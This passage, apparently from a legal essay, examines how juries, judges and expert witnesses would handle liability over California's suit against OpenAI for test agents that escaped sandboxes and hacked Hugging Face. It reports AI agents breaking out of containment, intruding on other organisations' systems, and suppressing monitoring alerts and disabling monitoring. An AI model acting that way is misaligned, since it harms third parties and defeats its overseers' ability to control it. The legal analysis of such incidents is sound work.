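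The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *In re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation* (1980), in which American television makers accused Japanese rivals of a conspiracy lasting about 30 years. It reasoned that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitles each side to a decision by someone who can understand the evidence and apply the law rationally. If a jury can't do that in a particular case, the right to a fair decision outweighs the right to a jury. The court thought a judge would be better able to do it, partly because judges have experience of civil litigation and can go back over the record. It meant the exception to be rare, and told trial judges to consider the size of the suit, the difficulty of its ideas and whether they could separate the issues.

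The television case never went to trial. The judge later granted summary judgment to the defendants, and in 1986 the Supreme Court largely sided with them. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement about complexity, and other courts have been reluctant to adopt the exception. A suit over one developer's hacking tests probably wouldn't qualify for it even in the Third Circuit. The technology is unfamiliar, but the events took weeks rather than decades, and jurors would mainly need to understand who knew about an alert and what they did next.

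The Third Circuit's principle is sound, because a verdict from people who could not follow the evidence is unreliable. But it only supports having a competent decision-maker, and a judge is one only if the judge can follow the evidence. A judge may not be able to when the disagreement is about how reliably one AI model can monitor another.

### England gives the question to judges

English courts stopped using juries in negligence cases without deciding that the cases were too hard for them. John Bolam still had a jury when he sued his hospital in 1957, but civil juries were already becoming rare. In *Ward v James* (1965), the Court of Appeal held that a judge should normally try personal injury claims alone, largely because juries awarded damages so unpredictably. Under the Senior Courts Act 1981, a party in the High Court can claim a jury only in a few kinds of case, such as fraud and false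 imprisonment, unless the judge decides otherwise. A single judge would almost certainly decide an English suit over escaped AI agents.

That judge would have to give reasons, which an appeal court could check and other developers could read. Those reasons would not become legal rules of the kind Holmes wanted, because the House of Lords ruled that out in *Qualcast (Wolverhampton) Ltd v Haynes* (1959). An experienced foundry worker had splashed molten metal on his foot while wearing ordinary boots. His employer kept protective spats in the stores but had not urged him to use them. The county court judge found the employer negligent because he thought earlier decisions obliged him to. The Lords held that those decisions did not bind him, because what reasonable care requires in particular circumstances is a question of fact. A judge's answer to that question does not become law, they said,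 just because a judge gives reasons and a jury does not.

This combination is attractive for a fast-changing technology. A judgment about 2026 sandboxes would explain what had gone wrong without binding a court considering 2028 sandboxes. The drawback is that one judge, instead of twelve members of the public, decides how much risk the public should bear.

### California sues OpenAI

Something close to the English arrangement may soon apply in San Francisco. On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in Superior Court there over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by any state over such attacks.

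California accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state did not plead negligence, although much of its complaint resembles a negligence claim. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight".

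The state's case so far consists entirely of allegations. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored repeated warnings. Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA* lists some of them, beginning with an agent that staff found on the internet on May 26. According to the state, the tests resumed on July 7 without closer monitoring. California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, although IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company had made only 27 such incidents public. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, which covered the Attorney General's weekly newsletter on November 22, still reported only the filing and did not mention an answer in court.

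Some of the allegations concern how well live monitoring works. The state says that in September OpenAI detected another escape within minutes, but the training run continued for about two more hours before human reviewers intervened. This appears to be the same September case in which a person began reviewing the alert within minutes. Both accounts could be true, which would suggest that the alarm worked but the response failed. The two sides also seem to disagree about what OpenAI monitored. According to Clubic, the complaint alleges that the company did not follow its agents' chain of thought live during training, whereas OpenAI has said that it already monitored many training runs that way. They may be using different definitions of "live". A court can require documents and sworn testimony on such points, which matters because California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation.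 Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta served a subpoena in September and that his office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

### Why a jury will probably not hear it

A judge alone would almost certainly try the unfair competition claim, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court* (Cantil-Sakauye, 2020) that such claims carry no right to a jury. Prosecutors from four counties had accused a debt-payment company of misleading borrowers. They sought civil penalties as well as an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, and the company argued that the penalties entitled it to a jury. The Seventh Amendment doesn't apply in state courts. California's own constitution preserves a jury for the kinds of claim that had one in 1850,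 chiefly claims for damages, but not for "equitable" claims, which seek remedies such as injunctions and which judges traditionally decided alone. The court classed the whole unfair competition claim as equitable, including the penalties.

Cantil-Sakauye favoured judges partly on grounds of competence. She thought that deciding whether a business practice is unfair takes a qualitative judgement, often based on earlier cases and regulators' guidelines, and that jury instructions could not adequately convey such an open standard. A judge must also explain the decision if a party asks, so appeal courts can review it and build up precedent to guide businesses. The point about precedent is a modern version of Holmes's argument and is open to Cardozo's reply. The opinion covers only the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, so it does not settle whether a judge or jury would try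 a suit for penalties under SB 53.

The same is probably true of the nuisance claim, which is likely to be modelled on the long litigation over lead paint in Californian homes. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company*, three paint companies appealed after a trial before a judge, who had ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for abatement, meaning the removal of the nuisance. LexPlug's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Prods. Co* records that the judge had struck out their demands for a jury. The appeal court upheld much of the decision but limited the order to homes built before 1951. According to the law firm Severson's summary of the ruling, there is no right to a jury when a public-nuisance suit seeks only abatement.

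OpenAI's best chance of getting a jury would be to show that the state is really seeking something other than equitable relief. When a plaintiff seeks both legal and equitable remedies, a jury decides the legal issues (vLex, *People v. Frangadakis*). Damages are the standard legal remedy, and Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack* mentions them among the state's demands. But the fuller list in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) consists of injunctions, restitution, civil penalties and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, none of which clearly requires a jury in this setting.

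Deciding so much without a jury is open to a respectable objection. Alexi quotes a passage from *People ex rel. Busch v. Projection Room Theater* (1976), which warns that an abatement suit denies defendants safeguards they would have in an ordinary trial. In a criminal prosecution for the same conduct, the defendant would have a jury and the state would face a higher burden of proof. The passage gives this as a good reason for judges to be slow to recognise new kinds of public nuisance, and an AI developer's internal testing would be one.

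### What the judge would have to decide

Bonta summarized the law as "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", according to Legal Reader. The hard part is deciding which safeguards are "proper", and the Unfair Competition Law gives the judge little guidance. Cantil-Sakauye noted that California's appeal courts use three different tests of unfairness to consumers, and she did not choose among them. Some courts weigh the usefulness of the defendant's conduct against the gravity of the harm, which is close to Learned Hand's algebra. OpenAI could argue under this test that realistic hacking tests make released models safer. Other courts require the plaintiff to tie the claim to a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation, which would make other developers' practices less relevant. Under the third test, borrowed from federal consumer law, conduct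 is unfair if the injury was substantial, benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it, and consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided a hacking test it didn't know about, but whether it was a consumer is debatable.

Part of the case may not depend on accepted practice. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. If the company promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, the promise was misleading, no matter how little its rivals did.

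The nuisance claim also involves weighing benefits against harms. According to IBTimes UK, California contends that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society. The judge would then decide that value question directly. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017), published by Justia, the paint companies lost even though no statute or regulation had declared lead paint inside homes unlawful. A Californian judge could therefore find against OpenAI over a testing practice that no legislature, agency or standards committee had yet addressed.

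OpenAI's public reply is that the suit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. This has some force as a complaint about fairness, because Anthropic's models also got into other organisations' systems, but it is weaker as a legal defence. A company can't excuse its own carelessness by showing that the rest of its industry was careless too, and if every laboratory had identified the problem, that supports the state's allegation that the attack was foreseeable. The reply would help OpenAI more if its lawyers could show that the other laboratories had looked for a reliable safeguard and that none existed in July, but OpenAI's own monitoring of other work makes that difficult. The statement came from a spokesperson, though, and the company's lawyers may argue something quite different.

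The penalties may matter less than the injunction. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. The total could be far larger if the judge instead counted the people OpenAI allegedly misled. The California Supreme Court counted violations that way in a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales.

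A judge who ordered changes to the tests would in effect be writing a safety standard for one company. fathomai, the newsletter of a group that favours independent auditors, criticises courts for defining reasonable care only after someone is hurt, and perhaps too late to give companies useful guidance. An injunction partly answers this criticism, because it applies to future tests and the judge can amend it. But it would be difficult to keep up to date. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's discovery, in October, that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An order that only required live monitoring might already be inadequate.

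Judges usually hand such supervision to someone else, whose competence must then be established too. In the paint case the trial judge appointed an organisation to run the clean-up, and the appeal court found too little evidence in the record that it was capable, neutral and willing. Finding a supervisor for OpenAI would be harder, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a developer or been paid by one.

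Jurors may still hear related cases. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) demands a jury in a private suit against OpenAI in Los Angeles. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida's claims include negligence and product liability. Both suits concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, but a company hacked by AI agents could also sue for damages and ask for a jury.

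By then a judge might already have settled some of the facts. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a judge sitting without a jury had found, in a case brought by the federal securities regulator, that a company had issued a misleading statement. The US Supreme Court held that shareholders suing the company for damages could rely on that finding, even though no jury had decided the point. State courts have similar doctrines, but they apply only where the issue is the same, so a finding of public nuisance would not establish negligence. Still, if the San Francisco judge finds that OpenAI's staff knew in May that an agent had reached the internet, a later jury may have to accept that as fact.

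## Expert witnesses and how courts screen them

An ordinary witness may describe what she saw, such as an alert appearing on a screen. Only an expert may give an opinion that depends on specialist knowledge, for example that the alert should have stopped the test. In most American lawsuits, each side chooses and pays its own experts. The judge then decides which of them may testify, a role lawyers call gatekeeping.

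Suppose Hugging Face's lawyers hire an engineer who used to run hacking evaluations at a frontier developer. She thinks a careful developer would have monitored such tests live in June 2026, and that monitoring would probably have stopped the July break-in. Both opinions would help the lawyers, but a judge could admit either one and exclude the other.

### Finding a qualified expert

An expert witness doesn't need a licence or a particular degree. Federal Rule of Evidence 702, as set out in the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, lets a witness qualify by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", and California's Evidence Code has a similar list. An engineer who had run AI safety tests for a few years would probably qualify.

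Finding such a witness would be harder, since most people with that experience work for a developer or for an evaluator that needs developers' permission to test their next models. Former employees may have signed confidentiality agreements or may still own shares. A judge can also disqualify an expert who has learned the other side's confidential information about the dispute. Academics are freer to speak, but many have never seen a developer's monitoring tools. Courts usually let lawyers raise a witness's financial ties in cross-examination rather than exclude her for them, so the jury would have to decide how much they matter.

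In federal court, a hired expert must normally sign a report listing her opinions and the reasons for them, the data she considered, her publications from the past ten years, the cases in which she testified in the past four, and her fee. California initially requires less, usually a short declaration of what she will say. In both systems, the other side can question her under oath before trial. To write anything useful, the engineer would need OpenAI's logs and alert records, which OpenAI would probably release only under a court order restricting their use. The best outside analysis of the incident might therefore stay partly sealed.

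OpenAI's lawyers would then ask the judge to exclude her.

### Frye and the "technical jury"

Federal courts long screened scientific evidence with a test from a murder case. James Frye wanted a scientist to testify about a lie detector that measured Frye's blood pressure as he answered questions. The trial judge refused, and the appeal court in Washington, DC, agreed. Van Orsdel (1923) wrote in *Frye v. United States* that the principle behind such testimony must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and psychologists and physiologists had not yet accepted the blood pressure test.

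A judge who applies *Frye* has to find out what specialists think of the science but does not have to understand it. In 1977 the Michigan Supreme Court described these specialists as "a kind of technical jury" that considers a technique before the ordinary jury does. The test also ensures that someone can criticise the technique in court. This is an advantage for frontier AI, where a company might offer results from a method that only its own staff understand. The drawback is that courts exclude a sound new method until specialists generally accept it.

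### Daubert and the judge's own assessment

The US Supreme Court gave federal judges a different task in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. Eight experts for the children relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the earlier data. The lower courts rejected this evidence because the field did not generally accept such methods as proof.

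The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye*. A trial judge must now make sure that expert testimony is both relevant and reliable. The opinion suggests several things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards exist for carrying it out, and whether people keep to them
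- whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it

General acceptance is now only one factor on the list, and testimony need not satisfy every factor. The testimony must also fit the dispute. In the opinion's example, an expert on the phases of the moon could help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but not whether moonlight had made someone behave irrationally.

The majority was confident that judges could do this work. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that it would turn them into amateur scientists, and later surveys of judges lend his concern some support. In 1995 the appeal court applied the new test and again excluded the children's experts.

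Two later Supreme Court cases completed the test. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals in electrical transformers, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. It also told appeal courts to overturn rulings on expert testimony only for abuse of discretion. Two trial judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same AI evaluation, and an appeal court could uphold both.

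*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) matters more for the engineer, because it extended the judge's duty from scientists to every kind of expert. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger, and an experienced tyre engineer blamed a defect after examining the tyre by sight and touch. The Court accepted that he was qualified but upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude him, because the judge had reasonably doubted his method of telling a defect from ordinary misuse. An expert must be as rigorous in court as in her professional work. Hugging Face's engineer should not diagnose a sandbox failure for a jury without reading the full logs if she would never have done so at her old job.

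### The current federal rule

The federal judiciary amended Rule 702 in December 2023. The party offering the expert must now show the judge that four conditions are "more likely than not" met: the expert's specialist knowledge will help the jury or judge understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact; the testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data"; it is the product of "reliable principles and methods"; and the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case.

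Daniel Capra, who advised the committee that drafted the change, explains the reasons in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Many judges had been leaving problems such as thin data or a misapplied method to juries, although the old rule already required judges to decide these questions. Experts also routinely claimed more than their methods could support. Capra proposed an explicit ban on overstatement, but the Justice Department opposed it and other members feared endless arguments over wording. The committee settled for the change to the fourth condition, which directs judges to examine the opinion as well as the method.

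That change could narrow the engineer's second opinion. She can conclude from OpenAI's replay of the July activity that similar monitors would probably have warned someone. To say that monitoring would have stopped the attack, she also needs evidence that staff would have acted on the warning. The dismissed alert of June 27 makes that harder to show.

It isn't clear how strictly judges will apply the new wording. Cruz (2023) found that federal courts admitted experts more often than they excluded them, and that practice varied by region. An appeals court can intervene when a judge doesn't screen at all. ALFA International, a network of law firms, points to *Sardis v. Overhead Door* (2021), in which the Fourth Circuit threw out a plaintiff's verdict because the trial judge had "improperly abdicated" the gatekeeping role. The decision predates the amendment by two years, so judges already had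 the power to be strict.

### California's rule

California's suit against OpenAI is in a state court, where the federal rule doesn't apply. Under the state's leading case, *People v. Kelly* (1976), a party offering a new scientific technique must still show that the relevant scientists generally accept it, that the witness is qualified, and that the person who used it followed the correct procedures. In *Kelly*, the prosecution had used "voiceprints", which are charts of speech, to identify a man making extortion calls. Its only witness on acceptance was a police officer who had built his career on voiceprints. The court doubted that such a committed advocate could fairly report what critics thought, and it reversed the conviction.

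A judge could have the same doubt about a researcher who invented a company's monitoring system and testifies that the field accepts it. Under *Kelly*, the court would then also require an impartial witness. Finding one might be difficult in frontier AI, because the people best placed to know what the field thinks often helped build the technique.

Most of the engineer's testimony would probably fall outside *Kelly*, since it is professional judgement and not the output of a new scientific technique. *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) covers such opinions. Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, said the university had botched a clinical trial of its product. Sargon's profit in its best year was about $100,000, but its expert estimated lost profits of between $200 million and more than $1 billion by comparing it with the world's largest implant companies. The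 trial judge excluded the estimate, and the California Supreme Court upheld that decision. A California judge must exclude an opinion that relies on material experts can't reasonably use, gives reasons that the material doesn't support, or is speculative, but must not choose between two reasonable experts.

Under this approach, an expert's opinion that standards should be higher may not be enough. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), in which a California appeals court ruled against a plaintiff whose expert offered only his personal view that standards should have been stricter. The engineer would do better to describe what developers were already doing in their training runs and explain why their reasons for doing it also applied to hacking tests.

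### Accepted methods and accepted practices

Under *Frye* and *Kelly*, a judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert by considering whether the method behind the expert's opinion is generally accepted. In a dispute about reasonable care, "general acceptance" refers instead to a precaution that developers take, which jurors consider when deciding whether the company was careless.

An expert's method can be generally accepted even when the safety practice it supports is not. The engineer might reconstruct the July attack from network logs, as security investigators do every day, and conclude that live monitoring would have given an early warning. Her method is generally accepted, although live monitoring of hacking tests was not. A developer could do the reverse, defending an ordinary offline sandbox with a new scoring technique that no outsider has examined.

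OpenAI therefore could not exclude the engineer's testimony simply by proving that few companies monitored these tests. It could make that argument to the jury instead. Likewise, a company that persuades a judge to admit its evaluation results has not shown that its safety practices are accepted, or even that the results are right.

### How AI safety evidence would fare

A model evaluation looks like ordinary scientific evidence, because someone runs the model many times and counts what happens. Other people can repeat the test if they can get the same model and environment, which usually depends on the developer. Part of the error rate is easy to calculate. Suppose OpenAI's expert says that a sandbox held through 300 test runs. If the true chance of escape were 1% per run, and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no escapes would be

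0.99^300 ≈ 5%

Three hundred sandbox runs without an escape can't comfortably rule out an escape rate of 1%, or about 50 escapes in 5,000 runs. The larger uncertainty is whether the model behaves the same way outside the test, and nobody has a reliable error rate for that. A judge would have good reason to admit the count but exclude a claim that the sandbox was safe.

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. If the engineer escapes from a copy of OpenAI's sandbox, she has strong evidence of a flaw, and the other side can repeat her steps. But a red team that finds nothing may simply have lacked skill or time. The error rate of red-teaming is unknown, and OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the agents escaped. Red-teaming should therefore usually help a plaintiff who proves a weakness more than a defendant who claims there was none. Hurwitz and Lu expect trouble for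 red-team evidence because courts are most comfortable with stable, tested engineering standards, and red-team reports have not yet reached that stage.

A safety case would probably have the most difficulty passing this screening. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the paper's example, a developer must show that its model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No realistic amount of testing could confirm a figure that small. The paper also reports that the method is at an early stage for frontier AI, and that even in older industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. A judge might still let an expert use one to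 explain a developer's reasoning. The opposing lawyer may find it even more useful, because a good safety case lists the assumptions it depends on.

Experts will also use AI, since few people could read thousands of evaluation runs unaided. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, confirms that Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI system's output. This leaves a gap when a party offers the output without an expert, perhaps through a technician who ran the monitor but can't say how often it is wrong. A proposed Rule 707 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The committee redrafted it in May 2026 instead of advancing it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says it could not take effect for more than three years.

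### A judge rules on an AI safety expert

The most relevant recent ruling concerns Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. Elon Musk called him as a witness in a suit claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Local News Matters reports that OpenAI accepted Russell's credentials but dismissed his opinions as personal views.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California admitted three of Russell's four opinions. He could tell the jury that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks unless people learn to control it better, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite those risks. OpenAI objected that the opinion about incentives rested on little more than Russell's word. The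 judge found that his experience and the evidence of huge private investment were a good enough basis for it.

The judge excluded Russell's opinion that the risks could become catastrophic. He had cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction without adopting them. An expert may not simply pass on what others have said, and she thought such unsupported figures could unfairly prejudice the jury. An expert in a hacking case who estimated the chance of a damaging escape by collecting colleagues' guesses would face the same objection.

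OpenAI also argued that Russell had offered no opinion on its specific safety practices. The judge replied that Russell's evidence could still help a jury decide whether the company had put profit before its charitable commitments. The objection would be much stronger in a negligence suit over hacking tests, where the company's specific practices would be the main issue. Russell is plainly an expert on AI risk, but the ruling doesn't settle whether he could testify about how a careful developer monitors a sandbox. At trial he was Musk's only expert on the technology itself, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*. ABC News reports that the judge warned lawyers against getting "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI.

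Courts can exclude a careless report even if its author is an expert. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford specialist in AI and misinformation, because it cited articles that an AI model had invented.

### From the witness stand to the verdict

If the judge lets the engineer testify despite the challenge, she first explains her opinions to the jury by answering questions from the side that called her. She can say that a careful developer would have monitored the tests, but the judge would probably stop her from declaring OpenAI legally negligent. OpenAI's lawyer then cross-examines her. He will ask about her fee, any shares she owns, and whether she monitored hacking tests live when she ran them herself. If she didn't, she will need to explain convincingly what she has learned since, and when others in the field learned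 it.

An expert can also be challenged on her choice of comparison. Hurwitz and Lu describe cases in which experts lost credibility or were barred from testifying because they mentioned a standard without applying it, or cited one that did not support their claim. But an expert can often testify without citing any standard, which helps when none existed at the time.

OpenAI's expert testifies next, and the jury has to choose between the two experts. In California the judge tells jurors that they need not accept any expert's opinion and should compare the reasons each expert gives. Jurors who can't follow the reasons may rely on the witness's manner or résumé instead.

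### Experts whom neither side chose

A judge can appoint an expert instead. Under Federal Rule 706, the judge may ask the parties for nominations. The expert must share any findings with both sides, and both can question the expert. California judges have a similar power. Judges rarely appoint experts, partly because they are used to leaving the evidence to the parties, and partly because they often learn too late that they need help.

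The best-known example is the litigation over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women said the implants had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing the federal suits from Alabama, appointed a panel of four scientists: an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. They reviewed the research and heard from experts for both sides. In late 1998 they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases. Lawyers recorded the panel's testimony on video so that other courts could use it. A committee of the Institute of Medicine reached much the same conclusion the next year, which is a good sign that the panel was right.

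The women's lawyers still challenged the panel's independence after discovering that one member, Peter Tugwell, had research dealings with Bristol-Myers Squibb, a defendant, while serving. Pointer found no actual bias and kept him on. It was hard to find four wholly independent scientists even in large medical fields, and it would be harder to find four among the people who understand frontier hacking tests. The panel took more than two years and could draw on a large body of published studies. A panel on the July break-in would depend mostly on OpenAI's own records, and by the time it reported, developers might have replaced the models and sandboxes involved.

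It could be more practical to appoint one adviser for a narrow question, such as whether the logs show that an alert reached staff. A judge can also appoint a special master to manage part of a case or propose findings, but the judge's power to delegate is limited. In 1997 a judge asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig to find the facts in a dispute over whether Microsoft had broken an agreement with the government by bundling its browser with Windows. An appeal court cancelled the appointment because the judge had delegated the central issues in the case without Microsoft's consent.

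In Australian courts, judges and lawyers often question opposing experts together. Before testifying, the experts meet and list the points they agree on. An expert finds it harder to exaggerate when an equally qualified colleague can reply at once, though a confident speaker may still dominate. The procedure suits trials without a jury, so a San Francisco judge could sensibly try it in California's suit against OpenAI. The experts might quickly agree on what the monitors recorded, leaving the judge to decide whether staff should have stopped the run.

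### Cheng's consensus rule

In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that *Daubert* requires judges and jurors to make expert decisions that lay people are not competent to make. He thinks they should decide whether the relevant expert community believes, for example, that a drug causes birth defects, and then accept the community's answer instead of deciding for themselves whether it does. Expert witnesses would mainly report what their field thinks. This goes further than *Frye*, under which the jury may still reject an accepted method's result.

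The proposal starts from the strong premise that lay people can judge what a field believes, using reviews, surveys and professional statements, more easily than they can judge the science. It would also make it harder to win a case with an eloquent witness whose views almost nobody in the field shares.

The main objection to the general acceptance test is that a whole community can be wrong. A California court admitted bite-mark comparison under the test in 1978. Capra reports that the president's scientific advisers later found most forensic disciplines subjective, with no known error rates. A survey of bite-mark examiners would have shown a consensus without revealing the problem. The Supreme Court similarly observed in *Kumho Tire* that general acceptance among astrologers would not make astrology reliable. The test therefore depends heavily on who belongs to the community, which a lay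 judge would have to decide.

Others object to the deference itself. Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller argued in 1993 that experts should educate jurors so that jurors can decide for themselves. This ideal is attractive and seems achievable for much of the Hugging Face case, such as who saw an alert and what they did. It is less convincing when two specialists disagree about how often one AI model can deceive another that is monitoring it. On that question, I would rather have a good survey of specialists than a jury's guess.

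A survey on live monitoring would have to include people outside the companies, since employees have a stake in the answer. It would also need a date, because specialists may have learned something by August 2026 that they did not know in June. If specialists were divided or had not studied the question, there would be no consensus, and the party with the burden of proof would probably lose.

Cheng's rule is best suited to the technical question of whether monitoring works. If a court also deferred to specialists on whether OpenAI should have monitored its tests, developers and their former staff would largely be setting their own standard of care. American courts have refused to let most industries do that since *The T.J. Hooper*.

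## What jurors, judges and specialists are each good and bad at

Cheng's consensus rule assumes that lay people can tell what a field's experts think more easily than they can judge its science. Researchers have studied how jurors and judges handle evidence since the 1950s, but rarely with evidence about AI. They know less about how well AI specialists would do the same job.

### How often judges and juries agree

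Researchers can rarely tell whether a verdict was right, so in the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel compared juries with judges. They asked 555 American judges to record how they would have decided the cases that juries were hearing in their courtrooms. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of 3,576 criminal trials. In 19% of the trials, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted, and in only 3% the jury convicted when the judge would have acquitted.

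*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 serious criminal trials from 2000 and 2001. Judge and jury agreed in 75% of them, but the rate ranged from 64% in Washington, DC, to 89% in the county that includes Phoenix.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Kalven and Zeisel's judges would have convicted in 83% of trials, and the juries did convict in 67%. If both had decided at random at those rates, ignoring the evidence, they would have agreed in

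0.83 × 0.67 + 0.17 × 0.33 ≈ 61%

of trials. Civil trials are a better test, because plaintiffs and defendants win more evenly and chance agreement is closer to half. As Hans (2025) reports in *Juries Judging Science*, Kalven and Zeisel found 78% agreement there too, and the juries who disagreed with the judge did not markedly favour either side.

Eisenberg and colleagues, like Kalven and Zeisel, found little sign that jurors disagree with judges more often in complicated trials. Jurors who couldn't follow difficult evidence should disagree more often, so this is a good reason to doubt that complexity alone makes juries unfit. It doesn't show that their verdicts in complicated trials are right, since the judge may have misunderstood the same evidence.

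### What jurors make of expert evidence

Shari Diamond and her colleagues recorded the deliberations of fifty civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Hans reports that the jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% were about the expert's credentials or experience, while a third were about what had caused the harm. The jurors who best understood the evidence helped the others and tended to have the most influence. A network engineer on the Hugging Face jury might therefore improve the discussion, but she might also spread her own mistakes, and neither side could cross-examine her.

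Richard Lempert reviewed thirteen long or technical trials that scholars or journalists had already examined closely, and judged eleven of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. In a trade secrets case, the chemistry seemed to baffle the jurors, but nearly all of them favoured a sensible outcome, because a fair verdict didn't require a chemist's understanding. The juries that did badly had often received poor help. In an asbestos case, the plaintiffs' expert said that the disease gets worse over time, and the defence called nobody to explain that its course varies. The jurors compensated every plaintiff as if they would all become as ill as the sickest. The sample is small and the ratings are one scholar's opinion, but the trade secrets case resembles part of the dispute over the July break-in, because jurors could decide whether OpenAI's staff ignored a warning without knowing how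 the agents got out of the sandbox.

In *Science in the jury box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues tested comprehension directly by showing 480 members of a jury pool a videotaped mock robbery trial. The evidence included mitochondrial DNA from hairs, a kind of DNA that many people share. The jurors understood it moderately well, although some made errors of definition and inference. Those with less formal education understood less at first and gained the most from deliberating. An article on the same experiment, also titled *Science in the Jury Box*, reports that a prosecution figure of 99.98%, the share of people the test would rule out, did not overwhelm the jurors, and that they made more errors in the defence's favour than in the prosecution's. According to *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2006), jurors who had a notebook with the experts' slides and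 a glossary did better than those who could only take notes.

People tend to take a 1% chance of a false match to mean a 99% chance of guilt. Such experiments look for this error, which would matter in a case about monitoring. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents escape in 5 of 5,000 test runs. The monitor flags all 5, but it also flags 1% of the harmless runs, or about 50, so only 5 of the 55 alerts (9%) are real. A juror who hears that the monitor wrongly flags just 1% of harmless runs may think any given alert is 99% likely to be real, and that an employee who dismissed one was reckless.

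Jurors also have trouble with rival experts. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera found that mock jurors could tell good research from bad. But when an opposing expert testified, they became more sceptical of expert evidence in general, including the good research. A party with a weak case might therefore gain just by calling an expert who disagrees. In an experiment by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett, a defence expert neutralised fingerprint evidence by saying that the print excluded the defendant, or was too poor to support any conclusion. Testimony about the method's error rate had less effect. This difference could distort a trial about AI safety, where an honest expert will often have to say that little is known about the error rate.

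### Judging a precaution after the accident

Jurors in a negligence case already know that something went wrong. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes two ways this can mislead them: hindsight bias makes the accident seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes people assume that whoever caused it was careless.

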